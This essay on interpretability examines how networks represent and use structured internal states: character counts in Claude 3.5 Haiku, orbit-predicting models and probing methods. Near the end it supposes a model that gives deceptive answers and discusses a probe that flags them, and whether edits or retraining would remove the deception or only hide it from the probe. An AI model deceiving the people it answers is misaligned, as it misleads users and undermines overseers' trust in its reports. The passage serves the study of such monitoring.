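*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, uses such a curve to decide when to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line and compare the total with the width of earlier lines. In one example, the maximum is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. "Tin" would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so "aluminum" has to go on the next line.

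Gurnee and colleagues averaged the network's states for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe can still recover the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² doesn't show that the states lie along a straight line.

One can also describe the same states as a family of detectors. Gurnee and colleagues broke the network's activity into separate features and found ten that each respond to a range of character counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and together the ten reproduce the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells along a track.

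T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models. It also warns that automatically generated labels for these features often miss their role in counting. Probes can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism by probing and made little progress, partly because they trained probes for quantities the network doesn't represent cleanly.

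To test whether the model uses the count, they replaced the average state for 42 characters with the average state for other counts. This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the curve. When they removed those dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. But like the Othello edits, these interventions replace one state with another and don't change the order of the counts.

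The model can also miscount. Inserting the characters "@@" into the aluminum example disrupted its prediction of a line break. Some attention heads that normally locate the previous line break also responded to "@@", which in records of changes to computer code can mark a place where counting should start again. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly resembled code. A natural explanation is that the model applied a rule from computer code to ordinary prose and so misrepresented the length of the line.

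### How the network compares two counts

The best evidence that the network uses relations comes from attention heads that compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. A simplified version shows how they work. Suppose an arrow represents each number, and every extra character turns the arrow by 2°. The head turns the count's arrow 10° further and then compares it with the width's arrow:

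score = cos(2° × (width − count) − 10°)

| Line width | Count so far | Characters left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 45 | 35 | 0.50 |

The score is highest when five characters are left, for every line width. A single rotation therefore works even for widths that were rare in training. But in this version, a full line also scores 0.98, so the head would barely distinguish five characters left from none.

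The real curve bends through more dimensions, which separates nearby counts better. The network also has several heads with different offsets. One head alone responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined output of several heads distinguishes them.

Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the network's weights. Before a head transforms the vectors for count and width, they are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their similarity is only about 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. After the transformation, the similarity is nearly 1 when the width is slightly greater than the count. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

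The curve alone would have been much weaker evidence that the network uses it. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracting its near neighbours and repelling the rest, and the points settled into a similar rippling curve. A network might arrange its counts this way just to fit many distinguishable states into a few dimensions.

The heads, however, do use the arrangement. Like the fan that compared an indoor strip with an outdoor one, they respond to a relation between two states that matches a relation between two lengths. They also don't seem to use a look-up table. A table for 150 counts and 150 widths would need 22,500 entries. If both curves lie in six dimensions, a head's scores depend on only 36 adjustable numbers, far too few to set each entry separately.

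Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two views of the same thing, and say that describing everything as separate features makes the mechanism look needlessly complicated. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that detectors and maps differ only in how we describe them. One could also use features to describe a network with a real look-up table, but no single rotation would summarise what its heads did.

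### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

A network can be very good at a task without using the structure a scientist would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, it predicted them poorly.

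By Newton's law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers on the network's predicted forces in five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass.

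They also tested networks trained on Othello, by training them further on small sets of boards with arbitrary labels. A network that had learned to generalize from board positions would give the same label to two games that had reached the same position, and would often give different labels to games that had reached different ones. On scales where 1 is perfect, a trained transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 for labeling identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

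These results are consistent with the edits to Othello-GPT, because a network may use its record of the discs to predict legal moves without building on that record when it learns something new. Whether a network uses a structure therefore depends on the task, and evidence from one task may not apply to another.

The orbit network isn't a clear case of a good map going unused either, because its map may be poor. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) probed the version that Vafa and colleagues had released. That version received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and a linear probe could recover the coordinates from its vectors for those tokens with an R² of only about 0.86. Points from a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. The network may record positions better in its later layers or in a form that a linear probe misses, but if it doesn't,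 it can't accurately calculate the distances that Newton's law requires.

Liu and colleagues then trained networks that took in coordinates as continuous numbers. They varied how many past positions each network could use, and probed for the gravitational force and the shape of the orbit's ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
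| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They infer that a network given two positions calculates forces, as Newton did, while one given a hundred fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler did. This is plausible, but the only evidence for it comes from probes. If it is right, a probe can recover force fairly well from a network whose method doesn't involve force. The network that fits ellipses may still use structure, though not the structure in Newton's law, and it made better long-range predictions than the other network.

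### Scrambling a network's states

A rearrangement test could provide more direct evidence of whether the network uses the structure. In the line-break task, just after the network had counted the characters, an experimenter would replace the state for each count with the state for a different count, following a fixed but scrambled list. Each count would still have its own state, and anyone with the list could decode it.

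The network would almost certainly make errors at first, but so would a network with a look-up table, because its later layers would respond to the old meanings of the states. The experimenter would therefore have to retrain only the heads that take in the count. For comparison, they would do the same after rotating the whole curve, which changes every state but preserves the distances between them. They would also leave some pairs of count and width out of the retraining and test the heads on those.

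| How the heads work | Rotated curve, practised pairs | Rotated curve, new pairs | Scrambled curve, practised pairs | Scrambled curve, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate entry for each pair | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| One rule for all pairs | right | right | mostly wrong | mostly wrong |

If the heads recover fully from the rotation but not from the scrambling, the network relies on how its states are related. The retraining must not add dimensions or layers to the heads, or it could replace the rule with a table, just as an electrician could replace the proportional heater with five wires. Partial recovery could mean that the network has, for instance, one rule for short lines and another for long ones.

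The experimenter could also apply the same permutation to the counts and the widths to distinguish heads that need only sameness from heads that need order. A head that only checked whether two numbers were equal would still work, because equal numbers would still have matching states, but a head that responded when the width was five greater than the count would fail.

Such a test would show whether a network uses relations among its own states, but not which relations in the world those states represent. There is little doubt about what the states represent in the case of line lengths, but for cities the experimenter would also need something like Williams's comparison between geography and word use.

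### Four kinds of probed feature

Features that probes find fall into at least four groups, and each supports different conclusions.

| Feature | Evidence needed | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable only | a probe succeeds on suitable new cases and controls | the network's activity carries the information |
| Used as a detector | changing the state changes the output in the expected way | editing the state can control behaviour in that task |
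| Used for its relations | the network fails when someone scrambles the states, even after limited retraining | the network should handle new combinations, and small errors in a state should cause small mistakes |
| Used for its relations in absent or hypothetical cases | the same, when the case is not in the input | the network can work out consequences before they occur |

A feature can be useful without being part of a map. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 answers are deceptive, and a probe for deception flags 90 of them along with 99 (1%) of the honest answers. People could then check 189 answers instead of 10,000. The probe could do this even if it responded to a single state with no useful relation to any other, and even if the network didn't use that state.

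Whether the network uses the state matters more when someone wants to change the model's behaviour. Editing the state may stop the deception if the network relies on that state to deceive, but will do nothing if the state only accompanies deception. In the latter case, further training might also break the link between the state and deception without making the model more honest. Even if the network uses the state as a detector, that gives no reason to expect states halfway between "honest" and "deceptive" to represent half-truths. Showing that they do would require evidence about how the network uses the relations among those states.

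The line-break study contains a modest example of the fourth group. To decide whether "aluminum" fits, the network combines the space left on the line with the length of the word, which it hasn't yet written. Late in the network, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, Gurnee and colleagues used this boundary to rank a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't about 91% of the time. When the word doesn't fit, the network has responded to a line it never produces. The network looks only one step ahead here, and nobody has yet tested this by scrambling the states. Planning a route would take a series of such steps, each starting from the result of the last.
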